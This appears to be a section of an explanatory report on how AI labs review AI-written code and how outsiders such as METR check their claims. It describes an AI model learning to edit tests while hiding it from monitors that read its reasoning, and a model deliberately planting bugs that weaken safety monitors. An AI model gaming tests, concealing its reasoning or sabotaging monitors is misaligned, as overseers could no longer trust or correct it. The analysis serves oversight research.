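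The third bug involved the code that chooses each next token. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a fault that sometimes dropped the most likely token. In August 2025 they rewrote that code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip. Removing a workaround that seems unneeded looks like sensible tidying in a diff. A reviewer would have had to know about the compiler fault to object, and nobody at Anthropic knew about it yet.

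Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, checked some answers by hand, and released changes to small groups of users first. Its tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The overlapping bugs also complicated the investigation because they produced different symptoms on different hardware at different times. Anthropic did not blame AI-written code, but the case shows that a lab's checks can miss a fault that users notice.

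A fault in training code may be invisible to users. When Anthropic released details of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it disclosed that a technical error had given its reward code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. Reward code scores what a model does in training, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had already released.

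Labs monitor models' written reasoning for bad intentions, so they try to keep it away from reward code. Suppose a model writes "I'll edit the test so that it passes" and then does so. If the reward code penalises that sentence, the model may learn to stop editing tests, or it may learn to edit them without mentioning it. A monitor that reads the reasoning would register the same improvement in both cases. The error weakens the evidence that Claude's reasoning can be trusted, though it does not prove that Claude learned to hide anything.

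Code review therefore affects safety even when a change seems unrelated to it. A bug in a test program might count a crashed safety test as a pass, and a bug in a monitor might make it skip conversations above a certain length. Either bug would make the model seem safer than it was, and staff might then rely on it to write and review more of the code. A model with harmful aims could also introduce such a bug deliberately, which is one reason Clinton's team treats agents as a possible insider threat.

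### What METR was allowed to see

Outside evaluators can check some of a lab's claims, and METR has examined Anthropic's several times. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

METR was more critical of a separate report from February, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too crude to reveal much about that risk, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, some of which appeared after the model's release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"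 section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

METR gained much more access later in the year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

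METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the models are changing faster while AI does more of the work, which makes careful review more important and leaves less time for it.

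The public can check only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk.

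According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Five months earlier, Anthropic had called human review a bottleneck. Readers can't tell whether the company has since made review faster without making it worse, has stopped requiring people to review so many changes, or is still slowed down by review, but not enough to prevent acceleration.

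Redaction can also make a company's public account sound more certain than its private one. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

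METR's work at Anthropic is strong evidence that an outsider with access to the data can find problems in a lab's claims. But METR was mainly measuring how fast Anthropic was improving its models, not auditing its code, so the findings do not show how carefully people or agents review that code.

### Measures that labs do not publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that would fill some of these gaps. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap if agents keep detailed logs and free researchers to check the agents' work. But it could widen the gap if agents produce more than people can check, or if researchers who no longer write code lose the knowledge to find mistakes in it.

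None of the three labs appears to publish the following measures regularly.

| Proposed measure | What it would help to establish | Closest public information |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI-written work with defects, by level of oversight | Whether less human review lets through more faults | Anthropic's test on past incidents |
| Time that researchers spend on oversight | Whether checking grows along with the amount of work | Anthropic's statement that review is a bottleneck |
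| List of actions that agents may take without approval | Which decisions no longer need a person | Clinton's general description of risk levels |
| Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that the lab's systems catch | Whether oversight would stop a hostile agent | Clinton's statement that staff try to insert malicious changes |
| Number and severity of real attempts by AI to subvert research | How much oversight the agents need | Individual cases that labs choose to disclose |

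The defect rate would be the most direct evidence, but a lab would have to interpret it carefully. If people review only the riskiest code, it may have more defects than unreviewed code, even if the reviewers do excellent work. Meta's published incident rates have the reverse problem. Randomly choosing which medium-risk changes people review, as suggested earlier for Meta, would avoid both problems.

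Chan and colleagues think measuring defects this way would take the most effort, because a lab would have to record how much oversight each piece of work received. Lists of what agents may do and records of researchers' time would be easier to start with. Chan and colleagues accept that some figures may be too commercially sensitive to publish, and suggest giving those only to auditors or government officials.

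Commercial secrecy is a better reason to withhold some of these figures than others. A competitor could benefit from details of a training method but would learn little from the percentage of merged changes that no person had read. Anthropic already has people check a sample of its automated approvals, so it could also report how often those reviewers would have rejected the change.
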